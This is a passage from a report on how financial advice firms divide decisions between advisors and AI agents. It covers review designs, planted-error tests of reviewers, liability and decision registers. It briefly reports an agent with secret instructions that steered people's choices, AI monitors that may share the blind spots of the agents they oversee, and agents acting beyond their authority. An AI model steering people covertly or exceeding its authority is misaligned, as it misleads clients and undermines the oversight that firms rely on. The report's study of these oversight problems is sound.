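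The AI's proposal also affects how the advisor sees the alternatives. People tend to start from the first number or answer they see and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. If the AI proposes selling $180,000 of bonds, she may adjust the list of bonds without asking whether the client should borrow instead. In an older experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices influenced them as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment, so asking an advisor afterwards whether a proposal swayed her won't reveal much.

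She may also see only the evidence that the AI has selected. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), a report on AI developers that delegate their own research to AI agents, cites an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their agent had secret instructions to favour. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen the option anyway, but a summary that left out the promised $60,000 could mislead an advisor in a similar way.

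People can lose the skill they need for review if they stop practising it. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI for other colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. The evidence for finance is mostly opinion. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* reports that some 60% of financial services leaders worry that over-reliance on AI may hold back employees' critical thinking and judgment. An advisor who hasn't worked out a withdrawal plan herself for two years may no longer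 notice what is missing from one.

The last cause is economic. Staff have less reason to develop judgment if an AI will decide anyway. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) makes this argument, which Espinal Maya draws on. In its model, a firm that needs an employee's effort may invest less in making the AI reliable.

The same logic applies to an advisor who formally makes the final decision but expects the AI to be right. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and she catches half of the errors, she finds one error in every 200 reviews. At two minutes per review, each correction takes nearly seven hours of work. She might understandably be tempted to skip the reviews, though that would be wrong.

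Paying an advisor for accuracy may not solve this. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that the task's difficulty may have limited participants more than their motivation did, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. Personal responsibility for a client is a stronger incentive than this bonus, but fear of blame can also lead an advisor to approve whatever is easiest to defend.

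### Five ways to design a review

The costs below use the supervisor's 120 approvals a day and the earlier rate of $150 an hour. The minutes are invented.

| Design | What the reviewer does | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's | 3 minutes a case: $75 a day for 10 cases, $900 for all 120 |
| Rejected options | Sees what the AI left out, and why | 1 minute a case: $25 a day for 10 cases, $300 for all 120 |
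| Exceptions only | Reviews only the cases that software flags | None if she spends the same four hours on 24 cases, at 10 minutes each |
| Second reviewer | Has a colleague repeat the review | 2 minutes a case: $50 a day... for 10 cases, $600 for all 120 |
| Planted errors | Reviews some invented cases without knowing which they are | About $850 a month for 20 cases, including 15 minutes to write each one |

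Having people judge a case before they see the AI's suggestion directly addresses anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply showing each suggestion with an explanation, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

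An advisor could use this method for decision 6. Before opening the agent's recommendation, she might write, "Sell bonds from the taxable account, but keep $60,000 ready for May." If the recommendation doesn't set aside money for May, she will easily notice. She may also stick with her own answer when the agent's is better, so the firm should ask her to explain her final choice either way. At $900 a day, the method is too expensive for every approval, but it makes sense for the few decisions that depend on her judgment.

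Showing reviewers the options the AI rejected is cheaper, but the evidence for it is only indirect. The Anthropic trial suggests that an agent can steer people when it controls what they see, so a fuller list should help. But many of the crowdworkers overlooked definitions that were on their screens, so a reviewer may not use the information she is shown. The AI could also choose weak alternatives that make its recommendation look good. To prevent this, the firm can have ordinary software list every account and every standard way to raise cash, whether or not the agent considered them.

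When people review only exceptions, they have more time for each flagged case. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 106,000 women in Sweden. Ordinarily, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and assigned most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists in that group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. The trial supports giving risky cases more attention, but it doesn't show that a firm can safely leave the rest unreviewed, because a person still looked at every scan.

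The design also depends on the software that picks the exceptions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and about 50 reach a human reviewer after further filtering. They note that at that pace, clearing 5,000 flags from a single incident could take years. An advice firm could face the same problem on a smaller scale if a faulty data feed triggered alerts on 400 accounts in one morning. It should decide beforehand who will help review the alerts and which actions to pause until someone has checked them. The supervisor should also check a few random cases that the software did not flag, to learn what it misses.

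A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%. For errors like those that only 31% of the crowdworkers caught, two independent reviewers would catch about 52%. The real figure would be lower, because colleagues with the same training often misunderstand the same rule. The second person should not see the first one's verdict, and should ideally start from the client's file instead of the AI's summary. Using another AI as the second reviewer is cheaper, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they oversee. A firm could keep a second human reviewer for large transfers, where a mistake may be permanent.

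Small details in the approval screen can also affect how often people reject figures. In half of the cases, Beck and colleagues required anyone who rejected a figure to enter the correct one. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their accuracy barely changed. A firm likewise encourages approvals if it lets an advisor approve with one click but requires a paragraph for every rejection. Requiring one line for either decision would at least make the effort equal.

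### Why the override rate isn't enough

Firms can easily count how often reviewers change or reject the AI's recommendations (the override rate). But they can't tell from a low rate alone whether the review works, because the AI may be making few errors or reviewers may be missing them.

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. One reviewer corrects those ten and approves the rest. Another changes ten sound recommendations without reading any. Both have an override rate of 1%, although the first caught every error and the second caught none and added ten. A third reviewer who approves everything has an override rate of zero, which would be right if the AI made no errors but here lets all ten through.

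The override rate is more informative when the firm knows how often the AI is wrong. If an audit finds errors in 5% of recommendations and the reviewer overrides only 1%, she can't have caught more than a fifth of the errors. A high override rate doesn't prove she is reviewing well either, as the rejected emissions figure shows. The firm therefore has to check a sample of both approvals and overrides against the right answers.

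### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A firm can test its reviewers with planted errors, because it already knows the right answer in those cases. Someone copies a real request, changes one important detail and puts it in the reviewer's queue. Pistillo and colleagues note that US regulators require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures for AI developers. The first is the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. The second is the share of planted flawed proposals that people override when a company reserves the decision for them.

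An advice firm can use both. Planting errors before the automated checks tests the whole process, while planting them afterwards tests only the reviewer. For decision 6, a good planted proposal would contain correct figures and a plausible explanation but leave the client without money for her daughter in May. An advisor who has formed her own view should reject it. One who regularly approves such proposals has formal authority over the decision but little real authority.

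If the supervisor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 60%. With only 20 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so she might miss most errors or catch four out of five. In the earlier example of a $25 review and a 1% error rate, the review would be worth its cost for possible losses above about $3,100 if her true rate were 81%, but only above about $6,900 if it were 36%. If she caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%. A firm shouldn't rank one supervisor above another because one caught 12 of 20 errors and the other caught nine.

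The mix of errors also affects the result. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, a reviewer would catch about 14 of 20 errors if 15 were wrong digits and five required knowledge of the rules to spot. With those numbers reversed, she would catch about nine with the same ability. A firm should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of error, and include subtle errors even though they take longer to write.

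Even a careful test probably overstates how well a reviewer catches errors. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, and planting errors also makes errors more common. A low score is therefore strong evidence of a weak review, but a high score is only some evidence of a good one. They also say that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the people who review AI agents' work at the leading AI developers, so the evidence for the method comes from airports and laboratories.

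Twenty planted cases a month would add less than 1% to the supervisor's workload of about 2,500 approvals. Staff should know that the firm runs such tests, but not which cases are planted, and the software must stop a planted order before it reaches a broker or bank. The firm can use the results to design its approval process. If the supervisor misses wrong account numbers, the firm should have software compare the numbers. If advisors approve unsuitable sales, asking them to make their own judgment first is more likely to help than telling them to concentrate.

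## Who answers for the decision: firm, advisor and supplier

Even a good review misses some errors, and someone then has to make up the client's loss. The firm owes the client proper advice and owes its regulator proper supervision of the people and systems that produce it. The advisor has her own professional duties, and some senior managers answer personally for the part of the business they run. The supplier owes the firm whatever their contract provides, which is often very little. One mistake can breach several of these duties or none of them.

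### The firm

A firm that assigns a decision to AI keeps its duty to the client, because she hired the firm and the AI agent has no licence to lose and no money to compensate her with. Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) quotes FINRA's annual oversight report as saying that the securities laws apply to generative AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool". IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, repeated the point at a conference on 15 October and added that firms need people who are accountable for AI processes and look at the results.

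In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision, on a small claim worth about C$800, does not bind American courts, but an advice firm would probably fail with the same argument. A US investment adviser also cannot use its client agreement to escape its duties under the Advisers Act, because the Act voids any term in which a client waives the firm's compliance. Warning clients that "AI may make mistakes" informs them of the risk but does not release the firm.

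Supervision is a separate duty, and whether a firm has met it does not depend on whether a client lost money. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* places final responsibility for supervision on the brokerage. The brokerage must keep written procedures, assign every registered person to a supervisor, and have a registered principal (a licensed manager) review its securities transactions, with written evidence of the review. It may select transactions for review based on risk and review them after the trade. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own work or report to the people they supervise. A firm would be sensible to apply the same separation to software, so that whoever configured an AI agent is not the only person checking it.

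The rule refers to the activities of "associated persons", and an AI agent isn't one. But it also requires firms to supervise the types of business they engage in, which would include trades that an agent places. That is an inference, though FINRA's warnings support it. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that the risks FINRA sees include agents that act without human sign-off or beyond their intended authority.

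The Advisers Act lets the SEC sanction an investment adviser that fails reasonably to supervise someone who then breaks the securities laws. The firm has a defence if its procedures should have prevented and detected the violation and it had no reason to think that people were ignoring them. A separate SEC rule requires written compliance policies and a yearly review. If an AI agent sells the wrong bonds and no person has broken the law, the supervision provision may not apply, because it depends on somebody else's violation. The compliance rule doesn't require such a violation, so it is probably more important for AI agents.

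### The advisor and her managers

An advisor can lose her livelihood over bad advice even when the firm pays the damages. FINRA can fine, suspend or bar an individual at a brokerage, and state regulators can revoke the licence of someone who gives advice for an investment advisory firm. CFP Board can withdraw a financial planner's certification.

Professional standards require an advisor to have a reasonable basis for what she recommends. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post on the website of CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, argues that this obligation still applies in full when a machine starts the trade, and that the reasonable basis must then lie in the system's design, including its limits and its rules for involving a person. This makes sense for a portfolio manager who helped to set those limits. It would be harder to hold an advisor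 responsible for the design if her head office gave her a finished product.

According to FINRA guidance on compliance officers, responsibility for supervision at a US brokerage rests with the firm and its president, who can delegate parts of it. The president remains responsible if the delegation was unreasonable or if he knows, or should know, that the delegate is doing the job badly. A chief compliance officer's role is advisory unless the firm gives her supervisory duties. A firm that names her as responsible for every AI agent may therefore be making her a supervisor without meaning to.

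The UK has a more explicit system. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered most advice firms since December 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of her areas, the FCA can discipline her only if it shows that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. If an AI agent caused the breach, she would have a good defence if she had tested the agent, limited what it could do and acted on early complaints, but not if she had never asked what it was allowed to do. The regime predates AI agents, so the firm has to decide which senior manager is responsible for each one. Advisors are in a lower tier. The firm must certify that they are fit for the job, and they must follow the FCA's conduct rules.

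### The supplier and the insurer

Leigh Coney, a consultant writing in Private Banker International, says that when somebody challenges the advice, the supplier "stands behind a contract, at most". The client usually has no contract with the supplier. She could try to sue it for negligence, but many US courts restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. In practice the firm pays her first and then tries to recover the money from the supplier.

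Business software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and cap the supplier's total liability at about one year's fees. If a product costs $100 a month for each of the firm's 40 advisors, the firm pays $48,000 a year. In an earlier example, a wrong tax setting cost 4,000 clients $300 each. If the supplier caused that fault, the firm would owe its clients $1.2 million and could recover at most $48,000, or 4%. To recover even that, it would have to prove that the supplier broke a promise, and AI suppliers often disclaim any promise that the output is accurate.

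A small firm is unlikely to get the cap on a supplier's liability raised much. It may have more success asking for specific promises whose breach is easy to prove, such as notice before the supplier changes the model or an alert whenever a data connection fails. FINRA recommends due diligence on suppliers of critical systems before and after signing. Coney has seen some firms rush to buy systems, then move client-facing work back in-house once they worked out who carried the liability, though he gives no figures. A firm that builds its own system has more control but no supplier to recover losses from.

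Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions insurance, covers claims that a firm gave negligent advice. Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional liability and other policies, covering claims that arise from almost any use of AI. With wording that broad, an insurer could refuse a claim over bad advice because AI had summarised the client's file. A policy that doesn't mention AI may well cover an AI error as ordinary negligence, but firms can't rely on this until insurers have paid or disputed more such claims.

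The deductible also matters when one fault affects many clients. Suppose the firm must pay the first $25,000 of every claim. If the insurer treats the 4,000 losses of $300 as separate claims, it pays nothing. If the policy combines related claims into one, the insurer pays $1,175,000, provided the policy limit is high enough. Before an agent starts work, a firm should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers AI-assisted advice and whether one software fault counts as one claim. UK advice firms have an extra reason to ask, because the FCA makes them hold more capital when their policies contain exclusions.

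### Four ways the tax-bill case could go wrong

In the table, "settled" means existing rules or long practice give the answer, and "inference" means the answer follows from rules that nobody has yet tested on AI.

| What happens | Who faces the client's claim | Who faces discipline | Who can recover from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor follows a faulty recommendation | Settled: the firm, and often the advisor with it | Settled: the advisor if she had no reasonable basis, the firm if it supervised badly | Inference: the firm from the supplier, up to the cap, if the supplier broke a promise |
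| The advisor overrides a sound recommendation | Settled: the firm, and perhaps the advisor, but only if her own choice was poor | Settled: the same test as for any other advice | Settled: nothing from the supplier, whose product worked |
| The AI acts within its limits and causes a loss | Settled: the firm, if it breached a duty | Inference: the firm and whoever approved the limits | Inference: rarely anything from the supplier, because the firm chose the limits |
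| The advisor uses a tool the firm never approved | Settled in most cases: the firm and the advisor | Settled: the advisor, and also the firm if it supervised badly | Inference: the firm from the advisor, if her contract and employment law allow it |

Suppose an AI agent can't reach a client's taxable account and proposes using her IRA instead. The advisor approves, and the client pays about $57,000 in avoidable tax. She can bring a claim against the firm and the advisor together, and arbitrators sometimes order both to pay. *FINRA Arbitration In 2026 And Beyond* describes a February 2025 award of $92.2 million against UBS and one of its brokers over a strategy of betting against Tesla shares, though that case didn't involve AI. In the UK, a client would normally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which deals with the firm.

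The advisor needs her own basis for the recommendation, so whether she deserves discipline depends on what she could see. If the screen listed the account as unreachable, she should have asked about it. If it gave no sign of the problem, the firm's choice of software and its testing look more at fault than she does. The supplier may have broken its contract by hiding the failed connection, but the cap would still leave the firm at least $9,000 short.

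**Overriding a sound recommendation.** The agent proposes selling bonds from the client's taxable account, which would incur almost no tax. The advisor instead recommends a loan against the portfolio, which at 7% costs the client $12,600 a year. The loan may be good advice if the client is about to sell her house and repay it within weeks, and recommending it doesn't become negligent because the sale later falls through. Under Regulation Best Interest, a recommendation is judged by what was known when the firm made it.

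The advisor is still in a more awkward position than if she had agreed with the agent, because the firm's records show a cheaper option that she rejected, and the client's lawyer will ask about it. A firm can reduce the pressure to agree with the agent by judging overrides on the reasons given at the time, as it would any other advice.

Suppose the firm later lets the agent close routine alerts and, within those limits, it closes the one about the client's low bond holdings. Her other investments then fall, and she loses the $21,600 from the earlier example. No advisor saw the alert, so no advisor's decision is to blame. Clients normally bear market losses, so the firm doesn't automatically owe her the money. She would have to show that the firm had a duty to monitor her account and failed to meet it.

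A regulator would probably ask who decided that such alerts could close without review, and on what evidence. In the UK, the senior manager responsible for the area would have to answer, and at a US brokerage, the supervisor who approved the rule. The firm has little chance of recovering its losses from the supplier, because the agent did what the firm had configured it to do.

An advisor may use a tool the firm hasn't approved, for example by pasting a client's account statement into the chatbot on her own phone and emailing the client the answer. A law-firm alert in National Law Review warns US brokerages about this kind of conduct. Its examples include staff who produce their own account reports to disguise poor performance, base recommendations on research that nobody at the firm has vetted, or let AI answer client emails automatically, including complaints they have no authority to handle.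 Recruits may also bring habits from a previous employer with looser rules.

The firm still has to supervise how its staff deal with clients, even when an advisor uses a tool outside its systems. The advisor gave the advice as part of her job, so the client can usually hold the firm responsible for it. The firm has only a weak claim against the tool's supplier, because the advisor accepted the consumer terms and the firm has no contract with the supplier. It may be able to recover its losses from the advisor instead. Independent brokerages often write this right into their contracts with advisors, while employment law in some states protects employees from such claims.

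A case about lawyers suggests that a good policy can protect a firm from discipline. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case because their filings contained citations that ChatGPT had invented. She didn't sanction their firm, which had told its lawyers not to use such tools without approval. Sanctions protect the court, though, and a client who had lost money could still have sued the firm.

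Arbitrators can also be stricter. InvestmentNews' *Dad’s Ponzi scheme costs son’s former B-D $2.7 million in FINRA arbitration* (2026) reports an award against Arkadios Capital to a victim, not a client, of a fraud run by a former broker's father. The case didn't involve AI, and supervisors are more likely to notice a fraud next to a broker's desk than a broker using a chatbot on her phone. Banning outside tools is also less effective if staff have nothing else to use, so Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms train staff and give them approved tools.

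### Cases so far

No FINRA arbitration award or disciplinary action over AI-assisted investment advice appears to have drawn public notice since the start of 2025, though a court, the SEC or a foreign regulator may have handled a little-noticed case. This absence is weak evidence that clients aren't being harmed, because many disputes end in private settlements. FINRA arbitrators also usually give no reasons unless both sides ask for them, so an award could involve AI without mentioning it. Clients also often lose. *FINRA Arbitration In 2026 And Beyond* reports that customers received damages in 47 of 140 customer cases that three-person panels decided in 2025, about a third.

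The SEC's best-known AI cases against investment advisers are about marketing. In 2024 it fined Delphia and Global Predictions a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, without ruling on the quality of their advice. A closer example comes from consulting, where a client sought its money back from the firm, as an advice client would. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund the government part of a fee of about A$440,000 after a report it had prepared partly with AI turned out to contain invented references.

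The largest relevant penalty comes from fund management. In January 2025, two companies in the Two Sigma group, which invests clients' money using computer models, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $90 million without admitting or denying its findings. According to the SEC's order, employees had recognised by March 2019 that weak controls left some models open to unauthorised changes, but the firm did not fix the problem until August 2023. In that time, an employee altered more than a dozen models.

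The SEC later charged the employee, Jian Wu. Its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023, making them largely copy the forecasts of others at the firm, while he presented them as original and collected millions of dollars in incentive pay. The SEC says this caused at least $165 million of harm to certain clients, which Two Sigma repaid. It wants Wu to give up his gains, pay a penalty and leave the industry. Federal prosecutors also announced criminal charges in September 2025, when Wu was a fugitive, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). No court had ruled on the allegations at that point.

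Two Sigma paid about $255 million over conduct of which, according to the SEC, it was also a victim. The post on CFA Institute's site treats the case as an example of "governance drift", in which software gains autonomy while oversight stays the same. That description doesn't fit very well, because the models didn't acquire more authority and a person is accused of changing them on purpose. The post also says the researcher altered live models for nearly four years, whereas the SEC's complaint says 21 months.

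The part of the Two Sigma case that carries over best to advice firms is the duty to fix a reported weakness. If a technician at the 40-advisor firm warns that anyone can change the agent's tax settings, and nobody acts, the firm will find it hard to claim later that its procedures were reasonable. The case is a much weaker guide when a language model gives one client bad advice without any human misconduct, because the SEC's failure-to-supervise claim rested on what an employee did. The size of the penalty doesn't carry over, because Two Sigma managed tens of billions of dollars and the settlement also covered a breach of whistleblower rules.

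### Blame without control

Requiring an advisor to approve an AI's work gives the client a responsible person, but it can also give the firm someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing emergency.

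Something similar could happen to the supervisor described earlier who has 30 seconds for each of her 120 daily approvals. The firm would still have to compensate a client who lost money, but it could fire her, or tell the regulator that its controls were sound and one employee had been careless.

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) found that some workers answered for decisions an AI had made. They interviewed 16 people in the US who used AI systems at work: six doctors, five bank employees and five people in management and shift work. The bank employees had to explain automated loan decisions that they often didn't understand. One said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, and they thought the system had missed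 this context. They had few ways to record such an exception or change the result.

The bank employees at least knew that they weren't making the decision. A recruiting director's position was more like an advisor's, since his team could reject the AI's recommendation but had to justify doing so. He said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The doctors kept the final decision and the responsibility for it, and mainly wanted help checking the AI's work. The study is small, and none of the bank employees advised on investments. It covered who had to explain decisions and bear the consequences at work, not legal liability. It shows that workers can end up answering for choices they don't control, but not how often this happens.

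The usual answer is that a licensed professional is responsible for the advice she gives. Clients need someone who understands their situation and can correct a mistake, and being told "the system decided" doesn't help them. An advisor who faced no consequences for approving advice would also have less reason to check it closely. Her licence means she shouldn't pass on advice she can't justify, whoever prepared it. Coney takes this view and recommends that a named person sign off on anything that counts as advice, though he also asks whether that person can do more than rubber-stamp it.

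The reply is convincing when the advisor has enough time, information and power to make a real choice. She needs time to examine this client's case, perhaps ten minutes for decision 6, and a workload that allows it every day. She must see the facts the agent used, the options it left out and any accounts it couldn't reach. Her refusal must stop the order, and refusing more often than her colleagues shouldn't count against her pay or targets. An advisor who has all this and approves the $57,000 mistake without opening the file deserves the blame.

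Even under good conditions, missing an error doesn't prove carelessness. The crowdworkers in the earlier experiment missed most of the errors that depended on knowing the definitions. If a firm's own tests show that most of its advisors miss a certain kind of error, it has little reason to discipline an advisor who misses it with a real client. The firm should improve the review or stop the agent from producing that kind of recommendation. If it can't give an advisor enough time to judge every case under her name, it has to send her fewer cases or hire another advisor.

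## Writing the division down

Advisors should be able to look up which decisions are theirs before they have to answer for them. A *decision register* is the firm's written list of decisions, showing which people or AI systems may make each one and within what limits.

The earlier table of assignments for the tax-bill case is a start, but nobody could run a department from it. It reserves decision 9, the release of the sale orders and the cash transfer, for "a named member of staff" without naming anyone. It also gives no amounts, no stand-in and no date on which somebody will check it again. A complete entry might look like this, with invented names, amounts and dates:

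| Field | Entry for decision 9 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the sale orders and, once the sale has settled, the cash transfer |
| Assignment | Reserved decision. The AI agent prepares and checks the orders but can't release anything |
| Who approves | Neil Garrity, operations, releases the orders and the cash |
| Limits in amounts | Above $100,000 for one client in any five business days, Joan Pruitt, supervisor, must approve first. Above $500,000, the chief operating officer decides |
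| Accounts and clients | Individual clients with non-discretionary accounts. Cash goes only to a bank account in the client's own name; payments to anyone else have a separate entry |
| Information the AI may use | The client's recorded consent, her holdings, open orders and verified bank details. It may not take bank details from an email |
| Who stands in | Lena Voss for Garrity, Paul Reddy for Pruitt. Nobody may fill both roles for the same transfer |
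| When the case must go to a person | Always, before release. The agent also stops work and alerts Garrity if an order differs from the client's consent or her bank details changed in the past 30 days. Garrity returns the case to the advisor if the client seems confused or under pressure |
| Required check | Garrity confirms the bank details by calling the client on a number the firm has used before |
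| Named owner | Martin Sayle, chief operating officer |
| System version | Order agent 2.3, supplier's model of 4 January 2027, settings file 18 |
| Evidence for the assignment | A wrong transfer may be permanent. At assumed error and catch rates of 1% and 50%, reviewing a $180,000 transfer is worth $900 and costs $25. Pruitt caught 12 of 20 planted errors in the last test |
| Review date | 30 June 2027, or at once if the model, the cash system or a named person changes |

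The dollar limit applies to a client's total over five business days because a limit on single transfers is easy to avoid, even by accident. Otherwise, two transfers of $90,000 would pay out the client's $180,000 without Pruitt seeing either. The stand-ins matter most in the weeks before the April tax deadline, when a transfer can't wait for someone to return from holiday.

Logging the system version helps the firm respond to a fault. Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* recommends policies for identifying affected clients, correcting the problem and documenting the correction. If version 2.3 turns out to be faulty, the firm can search its logs for the clients whose orders that version prepared.

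If the firm has eight services with ten decisions each, and each entry takes two hours to write, the full register takes 160 hours and costs $24,000 at the earlier rate of $150 an hour. Many services share decisions such as releasing cash, so the real total should be lower. The firm can begin with the decisions that move money or send something to a client.

### "A human remains in the loop"

Suppose the firm's whole policy were the sentence "A human remains in the loop." The entry above would satisfy it, but so would an assistant who glances at a list of transfers the day after the cash has gone. The sentence leaves these questions open:

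- Which person decides, and who decides when that person is away?
- Does the person decide before the cash leaves, or check afterwards?
- What must the reviewer look at, and is it enough to accept the AI's proposal unchanged?
- Above what amount does a second person have to agree?
- Which clients and accounts need different treatment?
- Can the reviewer stop the transfer, and who hears about it?
- Does the policy cover choices that look like preparation, such as leaving an account out of a search?
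- Which version of the software did the firm assess, and what evidence is there that the review works?

A firm owes its clients the same duties however vague its policy is, and a detailed register gives it more evidence that it met them than a vague policy does. However, staff can remember a short policy, and it rarely goes out of date. A detailed register also gives a client's lawyer a precise standard to hold the firm to, and National Law Review warns that documents produced in an SEC examination may later be used in enforcement actions or private lawsuits. The main danger is a register that describes more careful reviews than anyone carries out, so the firm should write down only what its staff do.

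Many firms have no formal policy on human oversight. The Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026) covered 411 US firms, whose compliance staff responded in April and May. Of these firms, 48% had a formal policy, plan or procedure for human oversight of AI outputs, while 86% had an acceptable-use policy and 86% kept an inventory of AI tools. Only 37% had procedures for testing and validating outputs, and 30% had policies on third-party AI. The organisers sent the survey to their own members, clients and contacts, who may be better prepared than other firms. Some of the 48% could also have policies no more specific than the sentence above.

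Human review of AI outputs seems to be more common than written rules about it. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* reports on a September 2026 survey of 261 compliance and risk professionals. People reviewed AI outputs on an ongoing basis at 60% of their firms and ad hoc at another 26%. Of the respondents, 81% thought their oversight matched the risk, but only 51% were confident that they could produce documentation of it at short notice.

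### The firm's other documents

The register has to fit the written supervisory procedures or compliance policies that the firm must already have. FINRA's supervision rule also requires a brokerage to record who its supervisors are and when each one served. The procedures describe how to carry out a review, while the register records who does it and up to what amount. If the firm attaches the register to the procedures as a schedule, it can replace Garrity's name without rewriting the rest. It should keep dated copies of old versions, because a complaint about an April transfer may arrive two years later.

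According to National Law Review's *SEC Division of Examinations Publishes Risk Alert on Annual Compliance Reviews*, an SEC alert of 14 September 2026 described some investment advisers that had assessed outdated versions of their own policies. Others had policies that allowed them to delegate services but no procedures for overseeing the delegates. The alert is about compliance reviews in general, but a firm could easily make both mistakes with an AI agent.

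The advisor's agreement with the firm should match her responsibilities in the register. If only the advisor may decide whether a recommendation is in the client's best interest (decision 6), her agreement should confirm that she may refuse any recommendation. A clause making her responsible for "all AI output" would contradict the entry for decision 3, because there the agent searches the client's accounts under a rule that somebody else approved.

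The supplier contract determines whether the firm can keep the register accurate. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the register may list the wrong version, and the firm's tests will apply to software it no longer uses. The contract should also restrict what the supplier may do with client data, since limiting what the agent may read is little use if the supplier can copy the same files for its own purposes.

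Whoever changes an entry should also check the firm's client disclosures before the change takes effect. In the US, these include the brochure describing an investment adviser's services, which is part of its registration form, Form ADV. Suppose the firm states in its brochure that a member of staff reviews every portfolio alert. This is true while a person confirms each closure the agent proposes, but it becomes false once the firm lets the agent close some alerts by itself. Wealthfront was fined, as described earlier, for a similar gap between what it told clients about monitoring and what it did.

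### Which records the rules require

No US securities rule lists AI prompts, outputs or human edits as separate kinds of record, but a firm must keep them when they fall into an existing category. Under the SEC's Rule 204-2, an investment adviser must keep the written communications it sends or receives about its recommendations, advice, orders and movements of client money, generally for five years. It must also keep a memorandum of each order that identifies who recommended the trade and who placed the order. Brokerages must keep communications relating to their business, including internal ones and any approvals of them, for three years.

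| Material | What the rules require | What is only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Nothing specific; a prompt counts only if it is also a communication or other record the firm must keep | Keep the prompts behind recommendations |
| AI outputs | Keep what the firm sends to a client about advice, orders or money | Keep unsent drafts and the options the AI rejected |
| Human edits | Keep the final version sent; no general duty to keep tracked changes | Keep the draft beside the final version, with a reason for any change |
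| Approvals | Brokerages need written evidence of their supervisory reviews of trades; investment advisers need the order memorandum | Record what the reviewer saw and when she decided |

It is unclear which prompts count as written communications about advice, but a regulator might include a client's question that an advisor types into an outside supplier's chatbot. The order memorandum also has no obvious entry for a recommendation that came from AI rather than a person.

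The records that rules require may leave out the most useful information. Suppose the agent proposes withdrawing the $180,000 from the client's IRA, and the advisor switches the withdrawal to the taxable account before writing to her. The letter and the order memorandum show a sound recommendation. Without the agent's draft, nobody can later tell that the AI made a $57,000 mistake or that the advisor caught it, so the firm can't calculate an error rate from its own cases.

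Lawyers and firms recommend going further than the rules require. Mondaq's *Risk #3* calls documentation critical because AI tools can change quickly. Financial Planning's *Biggest compliance headache today?* describes a firm that logs prompts and outputs for audits. But every stored prompt may contain private financial details that a thief could steal. InvestmentNews' *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (2026) reports that some firms already keep client data well beyond the five-year minimum because it is valuable for training AI. A firm can limit the risk by keeping full records for decisions that affect a client's money and deleting routine drafts on a fixed schedule, unless a rule requires keeping them.

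### What SEC examiners will look for

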